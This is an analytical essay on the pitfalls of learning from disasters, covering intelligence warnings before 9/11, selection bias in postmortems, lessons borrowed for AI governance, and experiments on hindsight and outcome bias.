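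- Prepare defences, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

The commissioners argued that applying these steps to aircraft would soon have shown that al-Qaeda needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Suspected terrorists taking flight lessons would then have been a telltale sign. The FBI's Phoenix memo of July 2001 described such students, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion. CIA leaders read about him under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but nobody had set up the warning system to look for this. The commissioners concluded that the methods had not failed, since "they were not really tried".

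This argument also relies on some hindsight. Analysts had applied the methods to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which they considered the greatest danger. Somebody would have had to choose aircraft as the next subject ahead of truck bombs, attacks on ships and sieges of embassies, and the commissioners knew which choice was correct. But the FAA's list of hijacking scenarios was short enough that its analysts could have worked through the steps for every one without knowing which mattered.

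The commissioners also listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, most of which involved particular suspects. In January 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa, but did not put him on a watchlist. In the summer of 2001 a CIA official asked an FBI analyst to review the old files in her free time. She discovered on 21 August that Mihdhar's companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, and both men were on the watchlist three days later. An FBI colleague then asked the New York office to search for Mihdhar but marked the request "routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply. Both men took part in the attacks. Officials could have looked for them sooner without imagining a suicide hijacking. Even so, the commissioners doubted that a watchlist alone would have prevented the attacks, because al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives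 could not enter the country.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, rejected the Commission's reasoning in a dissent in The New York Times on 29 August 2004. In the extracts in Memex's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he accepts that opportunities were missed, but not that this proves a failure of the whole system. He thought bad luck, the enemy's skill and the almost infinite number of targets could explain the surprise. He also thought it "almost impossible to take effective action to prevent something that hasn't occurred previously". No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, and months before the attacks the director of a Pentagon agency had written that the country had solved the problem of hijacking and bombing. Travellers would have resented the cost and delay of tighter security.

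Posner's claim is too strong. In July 2001 Italy closed the airspace over Genoa and placed anti-aircraft batteries at its airport to protect a meeting of world leaders, although nobody had attacked such a meeting from the air. But these measures affected one city for a few days. Tighter security at every American airport would have lasted for years, and Posner is probably right that the public would not have accepted it before the attacks. His argument is weaker for less disruptive measures, such as an earlier search for Mihdhar.

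In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that what people did usually made sense to them, given their goals, their knowledge and what they were paying attention to, and that investigators should find out why. When Mihdhar left Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, for instance, local officials learned that a companion was called Alhazmi. Analysts at the National Security Agency could have identified the man from their own database, but nobody asked them to. By Dekker's standard, the officials did nothing unreasonable. The standard is less useful for judging senior managers, whose ignorance may result from their own decisions about what their staff look for and which agencies share information.

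### What a screen does with a thousand warnings

The number of warnings affects how well analysts can pick out a true one. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, one of them true, and its analysts use a screening method that flags 90% of true warnings and 5% of false ones. On average they flag 0.9 true warnings and 49.95 false ones, so about 1.8% of the flagged warnings are true (0.9 ÷ 50.85).

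The method is good, because a flagged warning is almost 18 times as likely to be true as one picked at random. But false warnings are so common that even the small share the method flags far outnumbers the true one. After a disaster, investigators find the true warning and see that analysts flagged it and nobody acted. Unless they also look for the other 50 flagged warnings, they will not see how ordinary the true one looked.

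Responding to every flagged warning could still be the right policy, even though more than 98% of them are expected to be false. Let C be the cost of responding to one flagged warning, and L the loss that a response averts if the warning is true. Responding to every flagged warning costs 50.85 × C on average and averts an average loss of 0.9 × L, so it is worthwhile if L is more than about 57 times C.

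The threshold rises almost in proportion to the number of false warnings, as the table shows for the same screening method.

| Warnings received for each true one | Flagged | Share of flagged warnings that are true | Responding to all of them pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 | 1.8% | 57 × C |
| 10,000 | 501 | 0.18% | 557 × C |
| 100,000 | 5,001 | 0.018% | 5,557 × C |

Reducing false alarms lowers the threshold much more than catching the last few true warnings. With 1,000 warnings, catching every true one would lower the threshold only from 57 to 51 times C. Halving the share of false warnings that analysts flag, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower it to 29 times C.

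### When acting on all of them pays

Whether a loss thousands of times larger than C is plausible depends on the response. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the 9/11 Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying threats from bin Laden instead of two. Suppose there were 100,000 warnings, as in the last row of the table, and one analyst needed a week to check each flagged one. Two analysts would have taken about 50 years to check the flagged warnings, and 500 would have taken ten weeks.

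The whole task would take about 100 analyst-years. Even if checking the true warning had only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the attack, it would take about 1,100 analyst-years for each attack averted, which seems small beside nearly 3,000 deaths. On these invented figures, a shortage of analysts seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the number of false alarms, which supports the commissioners' complaints about leads that nobody followed up.

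The same calculation can rule out expensive responses. Mobilising an army or closing airports 5,001 times would be absurd. But one measure can sometimes address many warnings. The commissioners suggested stronger cockpit doors, which would have protected against hijackers who wanted hostages as well as those who wanted to crash the plane. The armoured reinforcements that Dayan sent to the Golan in 1973 would have helped against a Syrian attack on any date. Copple similarly thinks military planners should stop writing plans that depend on an unambiguous warning and prepare to act on ambiguous ones.

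The formula leaves out how a false alarm affects the response to the next warning. In May 1973 Israeli commanders thought war was more likely than they did in October. Elazar had been wrong in May, and Betts reports him complaining that he could not argue effectively against the intelligence officers afterwards, so he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right. Posner's later books make the same point about dissenters, according to *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review. A mistaken dissenter takes the blame alone, whereas people in a mistaken consensus share it, and each false alarm makes others less alert. If this fatigue halved the chance that officials would act on the true warning, the threshold in the first example would double to 113 times C.

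Other apparent false alarms are warnings that worked, because the enemy cancelled its attack after learning that it had lost the advantage of surprise. Warnings about the embassies that al-Qaeda may have planned to attack in 2001, for example, count as false alarms if no attack followed. Any count of false alarms will therefore include some successful warnings, so the true threshold is somewhat lower than the formula implies.

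The most uncertain numbers are the 90% and the 5%, since nobody knows how well analysts can separate true warnings from false ones before the event. If the two look exactly alike, as the strongest reading of Wohlstetter implies, any method will flag both at the same rate. Screening then achieves nothing, and with 1,000 warnings the loss would have to exceed 1,000 times the cost of one response to justify responding. Turner and Choo's argument requires a method that does much better.

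## The case that the choice of disasters decides the lesson

Nobody can work out the 5% in that example by studying disasters, because false warnings are about events that never happened, and inquiries seldom investigate those. Critics of postmortems think the same gap undermines conclusions about causes, even when every disaster is described fairly.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who wrote several studies of intelligence failures, held that the choice of disasters decides the lesson. He thought the results of most government postmortems were "limited and often misleading", and one of his clearest illustrations comes from the Iraq war. Britain joined the American invasion in 2003, justifying it in public mainly by claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam had no active weapons programmes, and in 2016 an official British inquiry led by John Chilcot,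 a former civil servant, criticised the way the government had gone to war.

Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, pointed out that the inquiry into the Iraq war existed only because people widely agreed that the war was an unnecessary failure. If Saddam had turned out to have weapons programmes, he thought, intelligence officers would still have been too certain and left their assumptions unexamined, but few people would have noticed. The prime minister, Tony Blair, had overstated the intelligence and bypassed normal procedures, but that would have looked like an ordinary way to handle a crisis.

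One of Chilcot's best-known findings has a related weakness. He concluded that the war was not a last resort because Britain had not exhausted its diplomatic options. Jervis asked whether governments ever exhaust them, since a state can go on negotiating even after the other side attacks. If he is right, the finding is true of almost every war, including those that most people consider justified, and it cannot explain why the Iraq war went wrong. Chilcot's team also examined the legality of the war in detail. Jervis noticed that the doubtful legality of NATO's intervention in Kosovo had not much troubled the British, and that people generally thought Kosovo had turned out fairly well.

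Before the invasion of Iraq, British and American intelligence agencies also judged correctly that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after him, but leaders in both countries took no notice. Any explanation that blames the error about weapons on analysts' habits of thought must also account for these correct judgements. According to *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), officials in three countries investigated the weapons error. Further inquiries into that error could add detail, but they could not provide a comparison with the correct judgements.

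### Two hundred organisations

Suppose that 160 of 200 organisations, or 80%, hold a core assumption that nobody has tested, and that the assumption is harmless. Disaster strikes 10% of the organisations that hold it and 10% of those that do not, or 20 in all. Investigators find the assumption in 16 of those 20, the same 80% as among all the organisations, and may well call it the leading cause.

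In another hypothetical case, the assumption is dangerous. Disaster still strikes 10% of the organisations that hold it, but only 2.5% of the others. Investigators then find the assumption in 16 of 17 disasters, or 94%.

| | Harmless assumption | Dangerous assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters among the 160 that hold it | 16 | 16 |
| Disasters among the 40 that do not | 4 | 1 |
| Share of disasters with the assumption | 80% | 94% |
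| Disasters avoided if the 160 became as safe as the 40 | 0 | 12 |

Investigators who read only about disasters would see the assumption in 16 files out of 20 or in 16 out of 17. Either result looks like strong evidence against the assumption. They cannot tell whether the assumption is linked to disaster unless they know that 80% of all organisations hold it. To find that out, they would have to count organisations that mostly never had a disaster.

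The same calculation works for other figures. The odds of finding the assumption in a disaster are the number of disasters with it divided by the number without it. Dividing these odds by the odds of finding the assumption in the whole population shows how many times as likely disaster is for organisations that hold it as for those that don't. The result is (16 ÷ 4) ÷ (160 ÷ 40) = 1 in the harmless world and (16 ÷ 1) ÷ (160 ÷ 40) = 4 in the dangerous world.

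If investigators find an assumption in 90% of disasters, the base rate determines what that figure means:

| Share of all organisations that hold the assumption | Chance of disaster for those that hold it, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 times as high |
| 80% | 2.25 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as high |

Nobody has measured the base rate of untested core assumptions, but it is probably high, because every plan depends on many beliefs and planners have time to test only a few. Narrower assumptions can be common too. Experts throughout the West shared Britain's focus on influenza, so this focus alone cannot explain why some Western countries lost many more people to Covid-19 than others.

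The choice of cases has also changed the conclusions of real research. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes re-examined three highly regarded studies in comparative politics. She tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to the outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. One of the arguments was that poor countries grow faster when their governments repress labour, which researchers had concluded from a few fast-growing economies in Asia. Geddes was illustrating the error of selecting cases by their outcome, so her examples show that it occurs in respected work, but not how often.

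A complete list of all 200 organisations would still leave room for mistakes. Even if the assumption were harmless, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no more than one disaster among the 40 organisations without it, and an investigator might then think it dangerous. Organisations that test their assumptions may also have more money or better staff, which could be why they are safer. Researchers can deal with this second problem by running trials of audits.

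Investigators also search much harder after a disaster. Suppose that in the harmless world they uncover every untested assumption in the 20 organisations that had disasters, but a lighter survey of the other 180 uncovers only half of them, or 72 out of 144. The odds of finding the assumption would be 16 to 4 among the disasters and 72 to 108 elsewhere, so a harmless assumption would seem to multiply the odds of disaster by six. This worry is realistic. According to *If you don't examine what worked, how will you know what works?* (2024), a post on the software practitioner's blog Surfing Complexity, incidents are one of the only occasions when organisations will spend time examining work in detail.

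### What drops out of the record

Assumptions that held are the largest group of missing cases. The post on Surfing Complexity makes this point about workarounds, the unofficial methods staff use to get their work done. People keep using a workaround because it usually works, so one that contributes to an incident has normally worked many times before. An investigator who recommends banning it after an incident may know nothing about the days when it kept the service running.

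Audits that found nothing wrong, and many that found a fault in time, are also missing from disaster inquiries. The Barings auditors' report on Nick Leeson is famous because managers did not act on it. If auditors at another bank found a trader running his own back office and managers promptly separated the two roles, there was nothing to investigate.

Sometimes the failures are missing from the sample. Jerker Denrell, in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), argued that managers learn mostly from the companies that survive. Suppose 100 companies adopt a bold strategy and 100 a cautious one. Half of the bold companies go bankrupt and earn nothing, and the other half earn twice as much as the cautious ones. Because of survivorship bias, anyone who studies only the 150 survivors will find that boldness pays, although it earned no more on average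 and bankrupted 50 companies. People who read only about bankruptcies may instead conclude that boldness ruins companies.

Near misses are especially useful because they show both a hazard and what stopped it. Aviation and medicine have schemes that protect people who report them, but the number of reports depends on how willing staff are to come forward, so a rise may reflect better reporting rather than greater danger. People can also mistake a near miss for evidence that they are safe. After the war scare of May 1973 passed quietly, Israeli officials became more confident in the conception, their assumption that Egypt would not yet go to war.

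Averted disasters are the hardest cases to count, as the dispute over the year-2000 computer fault shows. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault, and 1 January 2000 brought only minor trouble. Sceptics concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, noting that countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries relied less on old custom-built programs and benefited from software its makers had already fixed.

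The sceptics were right to look at countries that had done little, since the countries that prepared thoroughly could not show what would have happened without that preparation. The remaining dispute is whether the two groups were alike. Engineers could settle part of it by running uncorrected programs with their clocks set forward to see what fails, but historians cannot run a similar test for a war that a warning may have prevented.

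### When failures are enough

Studying failures alone is enough to test some claims. Douglas Dion argued in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998) that selecting cases by their outcome is legitimate when the claim concerns a necessary condition, something without which the outcome cannot happen. Suppose someone claims that no organisation has a disaster unless it holds an untested core assumption. A single disaster at an organisation without such an assumption would refute this, and nothing about organisations without disasters could. In both of the imaginary worlds above, the disasters among the 40 organisations would refute the claim.

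If every disaster does show the assumption, the strength of the evidence depends on how common the assumption is among all organisations. When half of them hold a harmless assumption, there is only about a 3% chance that five disasters out of five will show it. When 80% hold it, the chance is about 33%, and investigators would need 14 disasters without an exception to bring it below 5%. A necessary condition can also be trivial, such as having a payroll, which probably every organisation that has had a disaster did.

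The claim Turner's followers would need is also hard to refute, because investigators can nearly always find some belief that nobody tested. To test the claim, they would have to define in advance what counts as a core assumption and as testing one, and then look for disasters that do not fit.

Some scholars choose failures deliberately. In *International relations*, Drezner and Narlikar introduce a collection of articles about well-intentioned policies that turned out badly, and admit that they are "quite consciously, sampling on the dependent variable", meaning that they select cases by outcome. They accept that this would be a problem if they wanted a general theory of war or sanctions, but they want to help governments avoid catastrophic losses, and they think a list of what not to do is enough for that. They compare this approach to minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the least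 bad worst outcome.

They also think their field pays too much attention to success, which is why people sell every aid package as a new Marshall Plan. They make an exception for the study of war and security, where failure is a common topic. The National Interest's *How America's Generals Can Learn from Their Errors* (2018) notes that American military analogies are overwhelmingly negative, such as "no more Vietnams", and that it often takes a fiasco to discredit standard procedures. So whether a planner has seen too many failures or too many successes depends on the subject.

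The argument for avoiding the worst works well when a precaution costs little. Suppose a planner thinks an assumption is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, in the sense used for the 200 organisations. Testing it would lower the chance of disaster by 7.5 percentage points if it is dangerous and by nothing if it is harmless, an average of 3.75 points. The test is worth doing if a disaster would cost more than about 27 times as much as the test. If the planner instead puts the chance of danger at only one in ten, the threshold rises to about 133 times, and many disasters cost far more than that.

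However, the planner could make the same calculation for every other untested assumption in the plan, and a collection of failures doesn't show which to test first when there is not enough money to test them all. The argument is also weaker when the advice is to avoid a policy, because governments then lose the benefits when it would have worked. Drezner and Narlikar recognise this risk and warn that their rule of doing no harm is not an excuse for inaction.

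Whether a policy counts as a failure also depends on when someone judges it. Drezner and Narlikar define a failure as an outcome that people widely recognise as far from what its instigators expected, and that leaves all sides worse off. They exclude policies that worked for at least a generation. Newspapers praised the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler, but people regarded it as a failure less than six months later. A researcher collecting successful treaties in autumn 1938 would have included it.

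Engineers have the best record of learning from failures. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) credits this practice with contributing to the low failure rates of aircraft, medical devices, railways and nuclear reactors. But engineers have advantages that people who study surprise attacks lack. They can often reproduce a suspected fault in a laboratory instead of inferring its cause from how often it appears in wreckage, and aviation authorities know how many flights ended safely. Engineers can still be misled if they leave out successes, as happened with a chart of O-ring damage before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986.

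### Studies that add successes

Scholars of intelligence have rarely compared failures with successes (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 15*). Jervis admits that he had urged others to do so but had not done it himself. Erik Dahl, a former American naval intelligence officer, did so in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when the Americans anticipated a Japanese attack, and also studied terrorist plots that the authorities had foiled. He concluded that prevention requires precise warning about a particular attack and leaders who are receptive to it.

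Dahl's conclusion fits the summer of 2001, when officials received many alarming reports but few details. Vague warnings can still be useful, because a precise warning may exist only because somebody followed up a vague one. Foiled plots are also an incomplete sample of successes, since the record leaves out attackers who gave up when they saw tighter security. Some of the foiled plots would have collapsed anyway.

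Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott went further in *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017) by pairing events within the same war. They began each pair with an attack that leaders had failed to anticipate, and asked whether those leaders had learned enough to do better the next time.

| War | Opening surprise | Later event | How leaders did the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1941 | German invasion in June | Battle for Moscow in October | Success |
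| Korea, 1950 | North Korean invasion in June | Chinese intervention later that year | Failure |
| Israel, 1973 | Egyptian and Syrian attack on 6 October | Warning on 12 October of a new Egyptian offensive | Success |

This design holds the country, the enemy and often the leaders constant. Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute much of the difference to the leaders' personalities, especially narcissism and the need for cognitive closure, a strong wish for a definite answer. They think better selection and training of people would help more than the reorganisations that usually follow an American intelligence failure.

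Dahl praised the book but doubted its account of learning. The evidence that Stalin learned from the German invasion was largely that he rejected warnings in June and listened to intelligence in October. Dahl thought the failure to learn in Korea needed its own explanation. Among the other reviewers, Jeffrey Friedman pointed out that General Douglas MacArthur was the main leader at fault over the Chinese intervention but was less involved in the first Korean failure. Keren Yarhi-Milo wondered how far the results apply beyond wars that began with a successful surprise.

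The successes may also have been easier. In October 1941 Stalin moved troops west because intelligence correctly indicated that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia. In June he had wrongly believed the same of Germany, so the contrast between a closed mind and an open one is less clear than the pairing suggests. In Israel the Mossad's warning of 12 October interrupted a meeting of Golda Meir's closest advisers and gave the army time to prepare. But Israel had already been at war with Egypt for six days, so nobody had to give up a belief that Egypt would not fight.

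A study of nineteen intelligence failures and successes supported a different explanation, which puts more weight on organisations. It suggests that biased beliefs are most likely to cause failure when the usual strategy produces good enough results and the alternatives look costly or uncertain. Strong shared beliefs did not always lead to failure, which a study of disasters alone could not have shown. However, nineteen cases are few, and anyone judging how rigid an army's beliefs were already knows how the battle ended. Adding successes therefore corrects for studying only failures, but not for hindsight bias. If warnings lie on a spectrum, as Ikani argues, researchers also have to decide where to divide successes from failures.

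### Lessons borrowed for AI

Writers on AI safety have drawn lessons from earlier disasters. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that companies building AI are ignoring what researchers have learned from accidents such as Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They describe six "unlearned lessons", including poor perception of risk, constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news, and match each to past disasters and to practices in AI companies. They took their cases from the literature on "several salient examples" of failure.

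Salient disasters are the ones people remember and have written about, so the sample contains no ordinary organisations. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster exist widely in the computer industry. If so, most companies with those preconditions have presumably not had a catastrophe. Those companies may be heading for one, or the preconditions may be less dangerous than the examples suggest. One disaster can also support several lessons, and Chernobyl is listed beside three of the six.

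Two of the examples show what a comparison would require. A test by risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The staff then changed a core assumption in the bank's risk model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. A researcher would want to know how many other banks changed similar assumptions at that time and survived. The submarine USS Scorpion was lost in 1968 after the US Navy had shortened its overhaul and left out safety work to return it to service sooner. Kroll and colleagues do not count the submarines that sailed after a shortened overhaul and came back.

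The paper does include successes, but as models to copy. Its main example is site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Kroll and colleagues think this helps engineers resist pressure to release products too soon. They do not compare these companies with others that adopted the practice and still had serious breakdowns, the omission Denrell warned about. They are more cautious about documents that record how a company built an AI system, and say research is needed to find out whether these reduce risk.

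Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, systematically reviewed English-language work that drew on nuclear history for insights about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server, the web and reference lists, and selected 43 works. This method is much more explicit than picking memorable examples, but she excluded work that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. The exclusion suits a review of the lessons scholars have drawn, though it means the 43 works cannot show how often scholars study nuclear history and decide that it has no lesson for AI.

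Hatz finds that scholars use the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI as a source of concepts and cautionary lessons, and as evidence that governments once considered radical proposals. She argues that a cautionary lesson does not require the two technologies to be very similar. She also reports that some of the scholars acknowledge that history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise, that the development of nuclear weapons is a single case, and that the historical record may be biased. In one of the 43 works, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even from a very secure laboratory. A secret project that never leaked would be much harder to find and compare.

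One of the cautionary lessons changes when the failure behind it is compared with a success. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in another of the works that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They draw the lesson that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also favoured countries that already had the bomb, and it was relatively successful. Boudreaux and colleagues say the difference was that by then both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Someone who studied only the Baruch Plan might advise against any unequal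 AI agreement, but the two cases together suggest that one can work if the strongest rivals both gain from it.

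## How much knowing the outcome changes judgement

Comparing failures with successes does not remove hindsight bias. The view that warnings stand out only afterwards relies on experiments that measure this bias. Most of them build on a paper that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 and a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, Fischhoff recalled that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced him. Fischhoff found a way to test the idea on people who could not already know the answer.

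### One war with four endings

Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities passages of about 150 words. One described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, another a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two described patients in therapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes, and the students estimated the probability of each. Some students were not told how the event had ended. The others read an extra sentence stating that one of the four outcomes had happened. Fischhoff chose that outcome at random, so the sentence was false for about three-quarters of them.

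The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha campaign, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this outcome occurred | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

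The British won, but students told that the Gurkhas had won also rated a Gurkha victory more likely than students told no outcome did. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the passages, and the students told an outcome gave it a higher probability in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points and at least 3.6. Being told an outcome roughly doubled its estimated odds, which would raise a 20% chance to about 33%. The effect on the odds was larger for less likely outcomes. Still, only 2.1% of the students told an outcome called it certain.

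The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students told of a British victory rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 on average, while students told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. This resembles what Wohlstetter described about Pearl Harbor.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome is sometimes reasonable. For example, someone who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown contents should slightly raise their estimate of the proportion of blue balls. Fischhoff acknowledged that nobody can give the correct probability of a unique event such as the Gurkha war, so the first experiment alone could not show that the informed students were wrong.

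His next two experiments dealt with this problem. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, but they still gave it 9.2 points more than uninformed students had. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Both gaps were slightly smaller than the original 10.8, but chance could explain the differences. In these experiments the informed students were making an error, because they misjudged what people without their knowledge would have thought. An inquiry member who says officials should have seen the danger is making much the same judgement as those 94 students.

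Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice how much an outcome has changed their view or notice but cannot undo it, though his data did not show which. The effect was also uneven: when students tried to ignore the outcome of the Gurkha campaign, two of the four groups gave the reported outcome a lower probability than the uninformed students had, and the group told of the British victory almost exactly matched them. Fischhoff attributed this to chance.

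### What forecasters remember having said

The same error affects people's memory of their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), Israeli students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao, during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, without warning, they had to recall their estimates and say which events they thought had occurred.

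After about two weeks, 67% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months the figure was 84%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been random. Under the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened would typically remember having said about 61%. The tendency to remember lower probabilities for events they believed had not happened was much weaker. Only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second round, though some of the absentees replied by post.

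The distortion makes the past seem less surprising. In their original forecasts, the students had given a 5% chance to many events, and they later thought that 16% of these had occurred. Hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had come true. Fischhoff and Beyth worked out how this could mislead a planner trying to learn from a failure. If he gave an event a 30% chance and later remembers having said 50%, he may resolve to prepare properly for anything with a 50% chance, and be caught unprepared again by the next event he rates at 30%. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the experiment in its account of how people judge intelligence work.

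### A good decision with a bad result

Outcome bias can occur even when everybody agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) designed the experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* to isolate it. They asked 20 American undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

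A bad result is normally some evidence about what the decider knew, because a surgeon whose patient dies may have ignored a risk that outsiders cannot see. Here the students had all the relevant information the physician had, including the 8% risk of death, so the death was no evidence about the quality of his reasoning. Because the risk was stated, they also had no reason to revise the probability of death, which rules out hindsight bias as the main explanation. Across the seven matched pairs of cases, students rated decisions with good results 0.70 points higher. They favoured the successful version in 44% of comparisons and the failed one in 9%, and rated the two equally in the rest, partly because many remembered their earlier answers.

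Baron and Hershey wrote that, when nothing else is known, it is reasonable to start by suspecting that a disaster came from a bad decision. But they objected to letting the outcome count again once the evaluator has all the information the decider had.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an answer they had given to another version.

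| Who chose the operation | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so these effects are large. They can't be compared directly with the smaller effects from 1988 because the design changed. Aiyer and colleagues also had no group that saw the decision without a result, so they could not tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Participants rated the decision lower after a failure than after a success, but the average rating stayed above zero, so on balance they did not condemn it.

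Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether a decision's result ought to count in judging it, and only 44 people said no. Nearly everyone else was applying a standard they accepted, which complicates the idea that outcome bias is a slip. The 44 still rated successful decisions higher (d = 0.64). They are the better comparison for members of an inquiry who have agreed to judge officials by what they knew at the time, because those members have also rejected that standard, although such a small group gives only a rough estimate.

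### Two replications that disagree

Outcome bias has held up better in replications than Fischhoff's original result. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants and found a clear bias (average d = 0.60). They also repeated a later experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not.

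Both teams chose the same experiment, so their results probably differ because of the samples, the materials or chance. If each team divided its participants evenly among Fischhoff's five groups, Seda and colleagues had about 86 people per group and Chen and colleagues about 178. With 86, a researcher comparing two groups would miss a true effect of 0.39 about a quarter of the time, but would almost never miss one of 0.60. The smaller sample therefore cannot explain the difference between the two results, though it could hide a moderate bias in Brazil. Participants may also have cared little about a short passage on an obscure event, translated for a different country, though nobody has tested that explanation.

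Seda and colleagues found a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Their reported interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that value, so one of the figures may be wrong. If the interval is roughly right, their data suggest a weak bias and are inconsistent with the size that Chen and colleagues found. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a second failure from 2024. Its summary is so similar to that of Seda and colleagues that both may describe the same project, which would leave one successful replication and one failed one.

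The evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond this experiment. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 150 articles and chapters on it, covering medical diagnoses, elections, court cases and general-knowledge questions. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. The average of Chen and Seda's results, weighted by sample size, is about 0.44. These figures may all be somewhat too high because of survivorship bias, since researchers who find no hindsight bias may have more trouble publishing.

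### A small shift near a threshold

An effect of 0.39 is modest, but inquiries and courts often have to turn a judgement of degree into a yes or no. Suppose people's ratings of how foreseeable a disaster was follow a bell curve, and each person finds the planners at fault if their rating passes a fixed threshold. Knowing the outcome moves the whole curve up. The table shows how the share finding fault would change.

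| Would find fault without knowing the outcome | If the shift is 0.12 | If the shift is 0.39 | If the shift is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 40% | 45% | 55% | 64% |
| 24% | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 15% |

A shift of 0.39 standard deviations turns a minority finding fault into a majority only if about 35% to 50% of people would have found fault without knowing the outcome. The bias therefore matters most to the verdict in close cases, such as the dispute over whether Israeli officers should have recognised the Egyptian exercise as preparation for war.

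Some experiments on legal judgement have found much larger shifts. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city deciding whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to guard against a flood. The city ought to pay if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Among people who considered the decision beforehand, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Among those told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. On the bell-curve model this is a shift of almost 0.9 standard deviations.

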